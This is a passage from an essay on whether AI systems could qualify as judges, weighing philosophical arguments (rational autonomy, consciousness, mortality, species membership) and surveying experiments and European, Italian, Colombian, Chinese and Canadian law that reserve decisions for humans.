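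Jeremy Waldron's *One Another's Equals* (2017) is about the people whom the law must protect. Waldron has to explain how they can be equals when they differ so much in intelligence, self-control and moral sense. He takes from Rawls the idea of a range property, which a thing has fully if it falls anywhere within a range. Rawls's example is a circle, where a point near the edge is as much inside as the centre. Waldron's example is New Jersey. Princeton lies well within the state and Hoboken is across the river from New York, but New Jersey law applies equally in both. Waldron bases human equality on abilities that work the same way, such as reasoning and making moral choices. People differ greatly in how well they do these things, but everyone within the range is equally a being who can do them.

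The idea explains why the law should not rank the appellant below a professor of ethics, but it needs further argument to cover her baby and her grandmother. Waldron proposes looking at a human life as a whole, so that the baby's future and the grandmother's past both count. He admits that people born with disabilities so profound that they will never reason are harder to include, and for them he relies on the kind of life that human beings normally develop. A critic can fairly say that he is then relying on the individual's species rather than her abilities.

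Fitness to judge also works as a range property. The weakest judge on a tribunal has the same authority as the best, provided both are competent. But if the range is defined by abilities, a machine whose abilities fall within it is also fit to judge.

### What AI judges can already do

Experiments have weakened one version of step 3, the claim that machines cannot apply the law to a complicated set of facts. For *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran used the materials of a real appeal from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether a general who had supplied forces that committed atrocities could be guilty if his help was not aimed specifically at their crimes. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, the legal scholars who designed the experiment, had varied the precedent, which supported either conviction or acquittal, and the defendant, who was either a remorseful man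 who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations and compared its 100 decisions with those of 31 judges and 91 law students.

The groups differed most when the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, the students about nine times in ten, and the judges only about four times in ten. The judges' figure comes from only a handful of people, because there were just 31 judges across the four versions. Sympathy appeared to influence the judges, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. The human judges therefore seem to have shown the gap between real and stated reasons that Tasioulas fears in machines.

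Posner and Saran then tried to make the model judge more like a human. When they told it that real judges take sympathy into account, it acknowledged the defendant's good works but dismissed them as irrelevant. They also gave it Lon Fuller's story of trapped cave explorers who kill and eat one of their party, in which five fictional judges give conflicting opinions. The model predicted that two of the five would acquit the general, but when asked to adopt each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. Sympathy made a difference only when they asked the model to respond as a legal scholar instead of a judge, and then it agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of how the judges leaned. In twelve of fourteen repeats of the original experiment with other models and settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

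When Posner and Saran released the paper in January 2025, they concluded that "Judge AI is a formalist judge, not a human judge." In the published 2026 version, they call GPT-4o "a competent judge", although the main experiment is the same in both versions.

Posner and Saran also tested other models in the later experiment about the car accident, where GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92% and the older GPT-4o 90%, while GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50%, slightly below the judges' 52%. The judges' departures from the textbook answer were systematic. The law called for the cap on damages in 46% of their cases, but they applied it in only 31%. In one version, South Dakota's loose standard pointed to the cap and the injured passenger was the more sympathetic party. Only about 18% of the judges who saw that version applied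 the cap.

Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to compensate a badly injured woman for only a third of her losses, and that the loose standard gave them "cover" for awarding her the full amount. Other judges may have mistaken which state she lived in. The judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, so the experiment may make them look worse than they are in court.

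A larger study, Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), directly tested how decision-makers weigh law against justice. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The humans balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking them to give reasons or showing them precedents had little effect. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people. They also varied much less from one decision to the next, which Katz and Zamir consider generally a virtue, though one with drawbacks.

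These results make it hard to maintain that machines cannot find and apply the law. The claim that they cannot balance law against justice has better support, but only for the models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025. More training might teach later models to do it, but progress has not clearly gone in that direction. GPT-4o and both Llama models avoided the damages cap much as the judges did, whereas the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applied it whenever the law required it.

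Such tests cannot settle other claims about machines. A higher score cannot refute Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection that AI judges lack a proper legal rationale, or show whether a judge has to be conscious, mortal or human. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner himself said that the reasons a model gives may not be what motivates its decisions. He added that judges belong to a complex institution that would be hard to reproduce, and that models learn from the official account of judging, which differs from how judges really decide. Even in a case that could go either way, he would want a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it", which is a request for someone to argue with rather than for a better decision.

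### Weighing reasons for oneself

Tasioulas's account of law relies on rational autonomy, the capacity to weigh reasons and act on them. The baby lacks this capacity and the grandmother has lost it, so it cannot be what entitles them to protection. Rational autonomy is a more natural requirement for a judge, and the experiments provide only tentative, conflicting evidence about whether machines have it.

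In Katz and Zamir's study, whoever wrote the instruction effectively decided whether law or justice would count. If one sentence from the court administrator could reverse a judge's sense of what matters, she would not have reached her own conclusion. Yet Posner and Saran could hardly change GPT-4o's approach, whichever philosophy they told it to adopt. This behaviour alone does not show whether the model has firm convictions, as a judge might, or follows a built-in rule against departing from the law, which is one of the explanations Posner and Saran consider.

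Judges get their convictions from parents, law schools and senior colleagues, much as a program gets its settings from its makers. A defender of human judges will say that a judge, unlike a program, can examine her convictions and change them. If this autonomy means revising one's views in response to good arguments, a machine could probably acquire it, and some people may think language models already do this within a conversation. If it means being the ultimate source of one's own choices, it is doubtful that human beings have it. Philosophers have argued about free will for centuries, and a state that based its courts on one side of that dispute could not expect citizens of every outlook to agree.

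The modest version is much less controversial, because any legal system assumes that most adults can understand a rule and decide to follow it. But it is also the version a machine is most likely to satisfy.

### The first-person point of view

In *Artificial Wisdom?* (2019), the legal scholar Joshua Davis assumes that a superintelligence will one day describe the law, predict rulings and frame legal arguments far better than any lawyer. He suggests that people might still have something to do even then, because the world may contain values as well as facts. A machine could calculate exactly how likely the appellant is to be attacked at home without determining how much danger a state may fairly ask her to bear. If values cannot be derived from facts alone, as David Hume suggested, then being better at facts gives a machine no advantage with values.

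His argument has three premises:

1. Judging requires moral judgment.
2. Moral judgment requires a first-person perspective, meaning conscious experience of deciding as oneself.
3. AI cannot have a first-person perspective.

Davis presents these as the beginnings of an argument and does not claim to have proved any of them. He finds the widest agreement on his first premise. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that an interpretation of the law must fit the existing statutes and rulings and must also justify them by showing them in a morally attractive light. Davis thinks a machine may become better than people at judging fit but could not judge justification if it cannot make moral judgments. H. L. A. Hart, Dworkin's opponent, denied that law must depend on morality but accepted that a legal system may tell its judges to make moral judgments. Davis adds that even those who keep morality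 out of the definition of law generally accept that judges often need it to apply the law.

This premise supports a human role only where the law calls for moral judgment, and Davis claims no more than that. It would have applied to the House of Lords' decision on whether women in Pakistan could be a "particular social group". It supports a human role less strongly in an appeal that plainly fails on settled law. If a court gave machines only the easy cases, somebody would still have to identify the hard ones, and Davis points out that judgments of fit and of justification are difficult to separate in practice.

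Davis supports the second premise by distinguishing means from ultimate ends. A machine with a goal can work out the steps towards it, but deciding what is worth pursuing may be possible only from the inside. A critic can reply that judges aren't supposed to choose ultimate ends. The Refugee Convention gives the asylum judge the aim of protecting people from persecution, and it could give a machine the same aim. Davis's best answer is probably that such aims are vague and conflict with others, so a judge who applies them has to decide how much each matters.

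Avery supports the premise with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment. A woman who knows no Chinese sits in a sealed room with a rulebook in English. People pass in slips with Chinese characters, and she follows the rulebook to put together replies. The replies are so good that people outside think she speaks Chinese, but she understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols does not amount to understanding, however good the results, and that computers only follow such rules.

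If the slips contained asylum appeals and the replies were rulings, most people would agree that the woman in the room had not judged anybody's case, even though she is human. The example therefore suggests that an appellant needs someone who understands the appeal, and that a human being who doesn't understand it is no better than a machine. It doesn't support the idea that being human matters in itself.

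The third premise is the weakest. Davis observes that the best scientific accounts of consciousness, free will and the unified self do not match what it is like to make a decision. He thinks AI may be unable to have that experience because it is a creation of science. But scientists describe human brains too, and their failure to capture our inner experience does not show that we have none. Likewise, failing to find such experience in a machine would not show that the machine had none. Davis's evidence gives us reason to doubt that we could tell whether a machine has such experience.

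The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that consciousness as we usually imagine it may be a kind of illusion that the brain produces. If he is right, machines may not lack anything important. Avery replies that human beings at least live inside the illusion. They treat reasons as their own and accept praise and blame, whereas AI systems, in his experience, don't claim to. This is a fragile basis for a permanent rule, because a company could train a model to make the same claim. Avery also acknowledges the suggestion that some AI may already be conscious without our knowing it.

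Religious writers have their own reasons for not relying on consciousness. Sullivan (2026), in *Dignity vs. consciousness*, gives a Catholic response in which human minds do more than process information because they grasp truth, goodness and beauty as objective features of reality. On that view, a machine might have experiences and still lack this grasp, which a judge needs most. An atheist who believes in objective moral truth could agree with much of this, but many others, religious or not, would dispute it.

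Almost every human being is conscious at some time, including the baby and the grandmother, though a person in a permanent coma may not be. Dogs are conscious too, so consciousness could be only part of what qualifies a judge. People disagree about whether a lawful decision requires consciousness, though few doubt that human beings have it.

### Mortality and a place among others

Vulnerability to pain and death applies more fully to human beings, and less to machines, than any other candidate except species membership. We know that everyone dies without needing a theory of human nature. A judge who can feel pain and fear death knows from her own case what harm a wrong refusal might do. A machine lacks this vulnerability because its operator can restore it from a copy.

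It is harder to show why a judge must be vulnerable. Most judges have never been imprisoned, and they learn what prison is like from evidence. The two Miami judges were both mortal but had very different asylum rates, so mortality does not guarantee sympathy. It may not even be necessary for decisions that look sympathetic. The Llama models that Posner and Saran tested have no bodies to injure, yet they tended not to apply the cap on damages to the injured passenger, possibly because their training texts treat such caps as unfair. Someone who still wants a vulnerable judge must value vulnerability itself, apart from any effect on the ruling. Vulnerability is a much better explanation of why the baby and the grandmother need protection.

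Susienka also appeals to the obligations that human beings have to one another. In *The Unbearable Likeness of Being*, Teo (2025) draws on the philosopher Carol Gould to give a fuller account of people as members of relationships. Gould rejects the familiar liberal view that a person is free if others leave her alone, arguing that people can use their freedom only with the help of others and under conditions such as education and work. Teo argues that human rights law already reflects this. She fears that AI systems cut people off from their surroundings by grouping them with people who have similar data, and by turning questions of justice into problems of optimisation.

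The baby and the grandmother both have a place in human relationships, since one is somebody's son and the other somebody's mother. Even if the appellant had lost everyone she knew, other people would still owe her things as a fellow human being. But Teo's worry is about how institutions treat the people they decide about. A human official with a points sheet can ignore a person's context as thoroughly as a machine can, and a language model that reads her whole story may ignore less of it.

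Relationships would not permanently exclude machines either. A person's place among others depends partly on how others treat them, including what the philosopher Cora Diamond calls our "modes of response" to one another. If people came to confide in AI judges, argue with them and resent their failures, the machines would have some sort of place among us. A defender could insist that the relationship must be mutual, so that the judge also cares how the appellant responds. But caring requires some kind of inner life, so the argument would depend on consciousness after all.

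### Capacity or species

| Characteristic | Do all human beings have it? | Could a machine have it? | Is it a contested view of human nature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational autonomy | No; infants lack it | Probably, in the modest sense | Only in the stronger sense |
| Conscious first-person experience | Nearly all | Nobody knows | Its existence is not, but its necessity for judging is |
| Mortality and vulnerability | Yes | Perhaps, if it had something to lose | The fact is not, but its relevance to judging is |
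| Membership of the species | Yes | No | The fact is not, but its moral importance is |
| A place in human relationships | Nearly all | Yes, if people gave it one | Partly |

Species membership is the only human characteristic that permanently excludes machines, but its relevance is also the hardest to explain. If a secular defender of human judges relies on a capacity, such as understanding or the ability to take responsibility, she can explain why a judge needs it, but any machine that acquired it would qualify. If she relies on species membership instead, she has to explain why it matters what kind of body a decision-maker was born with.

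Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, defend rights for some possible AIs on the principle that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, the two must differ in some relevant way. Their principle is about whom we must care for, but a similar one seems right for public office. If the tribunal accepts one candidate and rejects another who can do everything judging requires, it should be able to say how they differ and why that matters.

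The philosopher Peter Singer made the charge of speciesism famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Speciesism is a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species, which Singer compares to racism and sexism. He argues that a pig's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a human being. Singer objects on behalf of beings with interests, so his objection may not apply to today's AI systems, which may have no interest in becoming judges. But when states barred women from the bench, they wronged the people who came to court as well as the women, because they denied those people good judges for no good reason. An appellant could make the same complaint about a rule against machine judges, even if the rule does not wrong the machine.

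Bernard Williams defended a preference for our own species in his essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He thought that things can only matter to someone and that the universe has no point of view, so he did not claim that human beings matter more to the universe. In his view, human beings are entitled to start from what matters to them, just as people may care specially about their own families. He also rejected the comparison between this preference and racism. Racists usually feel they must give a further reason for treating people badly, such as a false belief about their intelligence, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason on its own.

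Williams then imagined aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that such societies need firm management, so they propose to take charge and painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. An opponent of speciesism might have to support them on principle. Williams thought the one question left in a debate about whether to side with the aliens is "Which side are you on?"

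This is close to what troubles many people about handing government to AI. Loyalty to the species, unlike loyalty to fellow citizens, includes the asylum seeker. Critics will answer that a dominant race could also have asked its members which side they were on. Williams can reply that racial loyalty divided people who could have lived together under common principles, while his aliens mean to rule us. But then the objection to the aliens seems to be that they would dominate us, and we would object to human conquerors for the same reason, however well they governed.

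His argument also applies more naturally to a rival than to a tool. If an AI system has no interests, it is not on any side, and human beings who use it to protect more refugees from wrongful deportation are not betraying their species. If it does have interests, it could be a rival, but it would also look more like a person whose claims we should take seriously. Loyalty gives us good reason not to surrender control of our institutions to something else, but less reason to forbid those institutions from using a machine for a particular appeal.

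One could combine the two grounds and require a judge to be both capable and human. Suppose an alien had lived among us for forty years, studied our law, understood what people told her and accepted blame for her mistakes. If we would let her hear appeals, then being human is not a requirement. We would need a better reason to refuse her than that law is by definition something human beings do. Avery, who takes seriously the idea that law may need human authors, warns that this definition assumes what it is supposed to prove. People's intuitions about the alien will differ, but Bosnia's use of foreign constitutional judges suggests that we can accept outsiders if we trust them to understand us.

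Some critics object to the dividing line between human and machine. The European Union calls its approach to AI "human-centric", meaning that regulation should have human values at its core. In *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Krištofík (2026) argues that both the EU's AI Act and the expert work that prepared it depend on an outdated liberal version of this division, which prevents the Act from reaching its own goals. Krištofík proposes a replacement that draws on the philosophers Luciano Floridi, who finds some moral worth in everything that exists, and Rosi Braidotti, who rejects the human being as the measure of all things. It would protect non-human actors and the environment as well as people, and Krištofík argues that it would also protect human values better.

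Krištofík is right that the division can mislead. In the Home Office's asylum system, a rule requiring only a human decider would not cover what the summarising tool did. But who may apply the law is a separate question from what the law protects. A state that requires human judges can still protect a river, so the requirement does not imply that only humans matter. Floridi's and Braidotti's views are also at least as contested as the liberal humanism they would replace, so they meet the standard of public reason no better.

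### If a machine qualified

The secular defender does better to rely on a capacity and accept that her conclusion is conditional. She can say that a judge must understand the appellant and be able to take responsibility for refusing the appeal, that many human beings can do this, and that we have no good reason to believe any machine can. Being human then serves as evidence of the capacity. We assume that other adults have inner lives like ours because they are built as we are and grew up as we did. A language model's fluent talk about responsibility is weak evidence, because the model learned to talk from people who had responsibilities. The state exercises power over the appellant, so it is fair to ask the state to show that her judge has the capacity the law requires.

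The burden may get lighter. In *About the Book*, which introduces his study of personhood, *The Line* (2024), Boyle says that chatbots are not conscious but asks what will happen when claims of machine consciousness become more credible. The law might then have to redraw the line between persons and things. A defender who relies on capacities would have to consider a machine's candidacy on its merits, which will be unacceptable to anyone who believes that only humans may ever judge.

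But a machine that met her conditions, by really understanding what it was doing and being able to take responsibility, would probably be a person in the ethical sense. The state could not simply own it, copy it a thousand times and make it hear appeals all night, so ministries would not get the cheap and tireless instrument they hope for. The state might have to ask whether the machine wanted the job and plan for the possibility that it would resign.

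## What secular law already requires, and the reasons it gives

Several secular states already require that human beings make some decisions. Their laws show which reasons persuade legislators and judges in practice, and many of those reasons depend on machines staying roughly as they are. The laws are poor evidence about which human characteristic justifies this requirement, because lawmakers did not settle that question first.

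### A right with exceptions

France pioneered legal limits on automated decisions. In 1974 the public learned of a government plan to link its files on citizens, and the outcry led to a data protection law in 1978. The law opens by declaring that computing must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. Its rules are strictest for courts, which may not base a ruling that assesses someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Officials and companies may use such a profile as long as it is not the only basis for their decision. A French judge therefore seems unable to base a sentence even partly on a score like the one COMPAS produces.

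The European Union adopted only the weaker rule, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. It appeared in a 1995 directive and is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives a person the right not to face such a decision if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if she explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, or if a statute authorises it. In the first two cases, she can still give her own view, contest the result and ask for a human being to intervene. In the third, the statute must contain suitable safeguards.

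A parliament could therefore lawfully set up the AI tribunal to decide the imagined asylum appeal. The appellant's file would probably reveal her religion or politics, so the statute would have to serve a substantial public interest. An explanatory recital also suggests that she should be able to ask for human intervention. Under the consent exception, someone who distrusts human officials can choose a machine's decision instead.

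According to the same recital, the safeguards are meant to correct inaccuracies, reduce errors and prevent discrimination. The recital does not mention dignity. These aims are good reasons to test a machine carefully, but they would favour the machine over an official if it made fewer errors.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 broadly. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank had then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency could say it had decided nothing.

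By this reasoning, if an official nearly always followed a machine's risk score for asylum seekers, signing the result would not make it a human decision. The reasoning less clearly covers summaries like those the Home Office uses, because a summary makes no recommendation, though it can shape what the official thinks.

The wording of Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to recast the right as a list of cases in which automated decisions are lawful. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human being could have made the decision. The EU's data protection authorities replied that the changes needed clarification, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. The campaign group EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states seemed to drop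 the changes. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The old wording stands for now, because negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

### Oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates how people use AI systems, rather than which decisions they may give them. It classes systems as high-risk if they help assess asylum claims or help judges apply the law. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The overseers must understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, and be able to overrule or stop it, as the Barcelona law professor Juli Ponce Solé explains in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales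 totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial* (2024).

When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, two qualified people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. But states may drop this double check in policing, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so asylum seekers may get less protection than other people.

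According to one of the Act's recitals, a judge's final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help interpret a law but are not binding alone. The binding articles do not forbid a state from fully automating a discretionary decision, an omission Ponce Solé regrets.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were to start in August 2026, but the member states adopted an amending regulation on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems for courts and asylum offices, and the later one to AI built into regulated products.

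The stated purpose of oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The amount required depends on how great those risks are, so a safer machine would need less oversight.

### Italy's reserve of humanity

Italian law has gone further, beginning with a dispute about teachers that Ragone (2026) describes in *Principio antropocentrico, riserva di umanità e decisione algoritmica*. Under a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to posts. The teachers did not know its rules, could not check its results and had nobody responsible to ask. In ruling no. 2270 of 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, called the algorithm an administrative rule built by human beings, not by the machine. The ministry therefore had to disclose how the algorithm worked, and judges could review it.

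Scholars now treat this ruling as the origin of Italy's reserve of humanity, the doctrine that keeps some official decisions for humans. But the ruling does not use the phrase, and it supported automation. The judges thought the constitutional principle of good administration called for routine sorting under rules fixed in advance to be done without human intervention. They added that a computer would not be negligent or malicious, as an official might be.

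In three more rulings later that year (nos. 8472 to 8474), the Council of State extended the safeguards to discretionary decisions and held that no decision may rest on an algorithm alone. Rulings in 2020 and 2021 stressed that a human must be able to check the automated result and confirm or reject it.

In June 2025, in ruling no. 4857 on public contracts, the court limited the safeguards to algorithms that make decisions, excluding those that only support an official. That limit is in tension with the SCHUFA ruling, which treated a supporting score as the decision because the bank relied on it so heavily. It also gives ministries a reason to describe their tools as supportive, a habit Stern calls "technology creep".

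Law 132 of 2025 then put the reserve into statute. Article 14 allows public authorities to use AI only to support decisions, for which a person remains responsible. Article 15 reserves for judges every decision about the facts, the evidence, the meaning of the law and the order to be made. In Italy today, a court therefore could not let a machine refuse the woman's appeal, however accurate the machine was.

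In 2026 an administrative court in Lazio, the region around Rome, gave human control of automated decisions an explicit constitutional basis (ruling no. 1895). It relied on equality, the right to a defence, and impartial and good administration. The Council of State had used the principle of good administration seven years earlier to praise automation, so that principle alone cannot determine who should decide. Ragone accepts that the line of rulings looks more orderly in hindsight than it was.

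Ragone distinguishes oversight rules, which govern how people handle a system, from the reserve, which keeps some decisions from passing to a system at all, however carefully people handle it. A person's signature on the machine's ruling is not enough to satisfy the reserve. Ragone suggests that a decision is truly human only if the person who makes it understands the system's limits, judges its output critically in light of the case, can really depart from it, and takes full legal responsibility. A referee in Nevada with five minutes for each unemployment claim would struggle to meet these conditions.

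These conditions are useful, but they assume that a human being should decide. Ragone thinks one should because some decisions involve weighing competing interests and using discretion that no calculation can replace. He writes that only a human being can do this with present technology and under present law, so his claim may not hold if either changes.

### Empathy and good administration

The phrase "reserve of humanity" spread from Spain. Ponce Solé first heard it from a colleague at a seminar and brought it into the Spanish debate about AI in 2019. He compares it with the Spanish rule that only career civil servants may exercise certain powers, because their secure position helps them resist political pressure. On this comparison, the reserve is a choice about which institution works best, and it doesn't imply that humans have a special nature, just as the Spanish rule doesn't imply that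 civil servants do.

His own argument concerns discretionary decisions, where the law leaves an official room for judgment. A program with fixed rules is unsuitable for these decisions because it settles the answer before anyone looks at the case. English courts say that an official with discretion must not "shut his ears" to an application. In 2015 Spain's Supreme Court struck down part of a decree for a similar reason, because it had reduced a discretionary review of medicine prices to a calculation.

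Machine learning is less rigid, but Ponce Solé argues that it lacks empathy. EU and Spanish law give people a right to good administration, which obliges officials to weigh every relevant factor with due care. A person's poverty, disability or honest mistake may be relevant, and in his view officials need empathy to understand what these mean to that person. He argues that machines can only imitate empathy because they do not fall ill, grow old or die, and he compares them with psychopaths in this respect.

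The comparison weakens his argument. He estimates that about 1% of people are psychopaths, so a large ministry probably employs some, yet no court annuls a permit because the official who granted it felt no empathy. The duty of care requires an official to find out that the appellant's mother has dementia and to give that fact its proper weight. The official's reasons can show whether she did this, but not what she felt. Empathy may well make officials better at noticing hardship. If so, it is a means to good decisions, and a machine that detected hardship as reliably would meet the duty.

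Ponce Solé also thought that machines could not explain a set of facts by making conjectures, the way people do when they use common sense. That was a reasonable judgment about the systems he knew in 2023, but current language models routinely propose and compare explanations.

Ponce Solé presents his conclusion as provisional. He would forbid the full automation of discretionary decisions "in the current state of the art", as a precaution, and would let a legislature make exceptions if it could justify them. In a footnote, he discusses a proposal by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and a co-author to give machines sensors that register threats to their own survival, creating a sense of vulnerability from which feelings and perhaps empathy might develop. He treats the idea as a hypothesis and does not expect such a change soon. If it worked, his argument would no longer exclude machines,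 because it depends on what they cannot do at present. The argument therefore does not establish irreplaceability of role.

Two other Spanish scholars, Gamero and Huergo, see no objection in principle even now. Gamero points out that authorities have discretion so that they can adapt to circumstances, and argues that in some fields a well-designed system may be the best way to adapt. Ponce Solé can answer with a point he takes from McCann, who fears that officials would hide behind the machine and stop taking moral responsibility for their choices. This objection is better than the one from empathy because it would still apply if the machine chose well.

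Statutes elsewhere also restrict the automation of discretionary decisions. Under German law, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a statute permits it and the decision leaves no discretion or room for assessment. Catalonia allows automation only where objective criteria can be programmed. How these limits would apply to an asylum appeal is unclear. Anyone who meets the definition of a refugee has a right to protection, so in one sense the tribunal has no discretion. But Ponce Solé treats applying vague legal terms that require evaluation as discretion, and "well-founded" fear seems to be such a term.

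### Colombia and China

In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether a health insurer could charge the family of an autistic child its usual fees for treatment. He put questions to ChatGPT and included its answers in his ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024. It found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot. If AI had taken his place, the family would have lost the right to have their case decided by the judge the law appoints. The court ordered the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines, and it set out several principles, including that AI must not replace human reason.

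If the answers really came too late to affect the decision, the case was easy. The court's test is harder to apply when a judge reads the machine's answer before deciding, and judges who want help will usually ask for it at that stage.

China's Supreme People's Court took the firmest position in an opinion of December 2022. The opinion promotes AI throughout the courts but bars it from replacing judges in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI output only for reference, and they bear the final responsibility. Unlike Ponce Solé's ban, this one would not lapse if machines acquired the missing abilities. Yet the Chinese drafting platform that Stern mentions suggests that a strict rule about who decides can coexist with machines that write much of what judges sign.

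The Chinese rule may also serve a different purpose from the Italian one. China's courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which can discipline a human judge. Tasioulas uses "answerability" to mean something a judge owes to the person whose case he decides, which is different from responsibility to his superiors.

### A delegate may not delegate

Common-law countries have an older rule that can lead to the same result. Someone given a power by law must exercise it personally rather than delegate it. Torkin Manes' *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, a Canadian law firm's note titled with the rule's Latin name, explains that the rule covers decisions involving discretion or judgment but not clerical work.

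On 22 April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court applied the rule to AI in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). A residential care provider claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for places it had kept available for nearly two years. An arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider had complained too late. His award cited an article and several court rulings that did not exist, and the provider argued that the arbitrator had let generative AI do part of his work.

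In Quebec, a court cannot annul an arbitrator's award merely because it is wrong in law. In one case, the judge, Martin Sheehan, rejected the argument that the outcome was contrary to public policy, but annulled the award because the parties had not received the procedure they had agreed to. The award would apparently have stood if the arbitrator had reached the same result through honest reasoning.

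This is the closest real case to the two refusals of the asylum appeal, because the fault lay in how the decision was made. The match is imperfect because the invented rulings also showed that the reasoning was bad. Sheehan would annul an award only for a serious breach that put the integrity of the process in doubt, so the case does not settle what a court would do with an error-free award written by AI.

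The Quebec Superior Court gave several reasons why an arbitrator must write his own decision. The parties had chosen him and could expect him to decide. Writing reasons also tests the decision, since people often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator must keep his deliberations secret, and typing them into a chatbot may break that secrecy. And the public might lose confidence in justice if it believed that an opaque machine had made the ruling. The court did not object to research assistants, clerks or reliable AI tools, provided that the decision-maker remains responsible for the reasons.

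Most of these reasons would not apply to a machine that everyone had accepted as the decider. If both parties had chosen an AI arbitrator, respect for their choice would be a reason to use it, and a system running on the tribunal's own computers could keep the case confidential. The point about writing is stronger, because human deciders lose something when they delegate it. But a machine that wrote its own reasons would not be delegating the writing, and whether writing them improves its decisions would need to be tested.

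The court also objected that computer programs follow a predetermined logic and cannot take human values into account. This describes older software better than language models, though Katz and Zamir's experiments suggest that these models can still be rigid.

Canadian immigration officials use Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays applicants' information more conveniently. Applicants complained in the Federal Court that the software had made the process unfair, and they lost because the evidence showed that an official had made the decision. The judges wanted to know who had decided, and the use of software did not settle that by itself.

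The rule against delegation cannot permanently exclude machines from decision-making. Torkin Manes notes that a statute can authorise delegation, expressly or by implication, as long as it sets standards to guide whoever receives the power. In the imagined appeal, the legislature has given the power directly to the AI system. That makes the system the delegate, so the rule, taken literally, would stop it from passing the case to a human being.

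### Four kinds of reason

The reasons that lawmakers, courts and scholars give fall into four groups, and each would lapse under different conditions.

| Reason | Where it appears | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Error control | Article 22's recital, the AI Act, the Quebec court's concern about invented rulings | Machines that make fewer errors than people |
| Accountability | Italy's Council of State and Law 132, China's 2022 opinion | Another way for someone to answer for each decision |
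| Competence under existing law | The rule against delegation, Colombia's ruling | A new law that gives the power to a machine |
| Dignity | France's 1978 law, Ponce Solé, Ragone | A good argument that respect for persons does not require a human decider |

Error control is the most common reason in EU law for requiring a human decision-maker, and the least secure basis for a permanent rule. Competence, the legal authority to decide, is a secure basis until the legislature changes the law, but it is circular as a justification. Saying that the law assigns an appeal to a judge does not explain why it should.

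Accountability is a more promising reason, but the word can mean two things. In its first ruling on the teachers, the Council of State traced responsibility to the people who had designed and adopted the algorithm. A ministry that accepted responsibility for its AI tribunal could satisfy that requirement. Law 132 goes further and requires a person to be responsible for the particular decision. This is close to what Tasioulas calls answerability, but the statute does not explain why people are entitled to it.

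Dignity plays a smaller part in these laws than the public debate suggests. It appears in opening articles and in scholarship, but the operative reasons usually concern errors, responsibility or legal powers. Ragone traces Italy's approach to the Kantian idea of the person as an end, but adds that the reserve does not follow automatically from dignity. The philosophical argument did not show why human worth requires a human role in decisions, and the legal argument largely doesn't either.

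### Enacting and justifying

These laws refute the claim that only a religious community can state and apply a rule that keeps decisions for humans. France has separated church and state since 1905, and China's ruling party is officially atheist. An Italian judge can apply Article 15 without any belief about God. This doesn't establish where the lawmakers' convictions came from.

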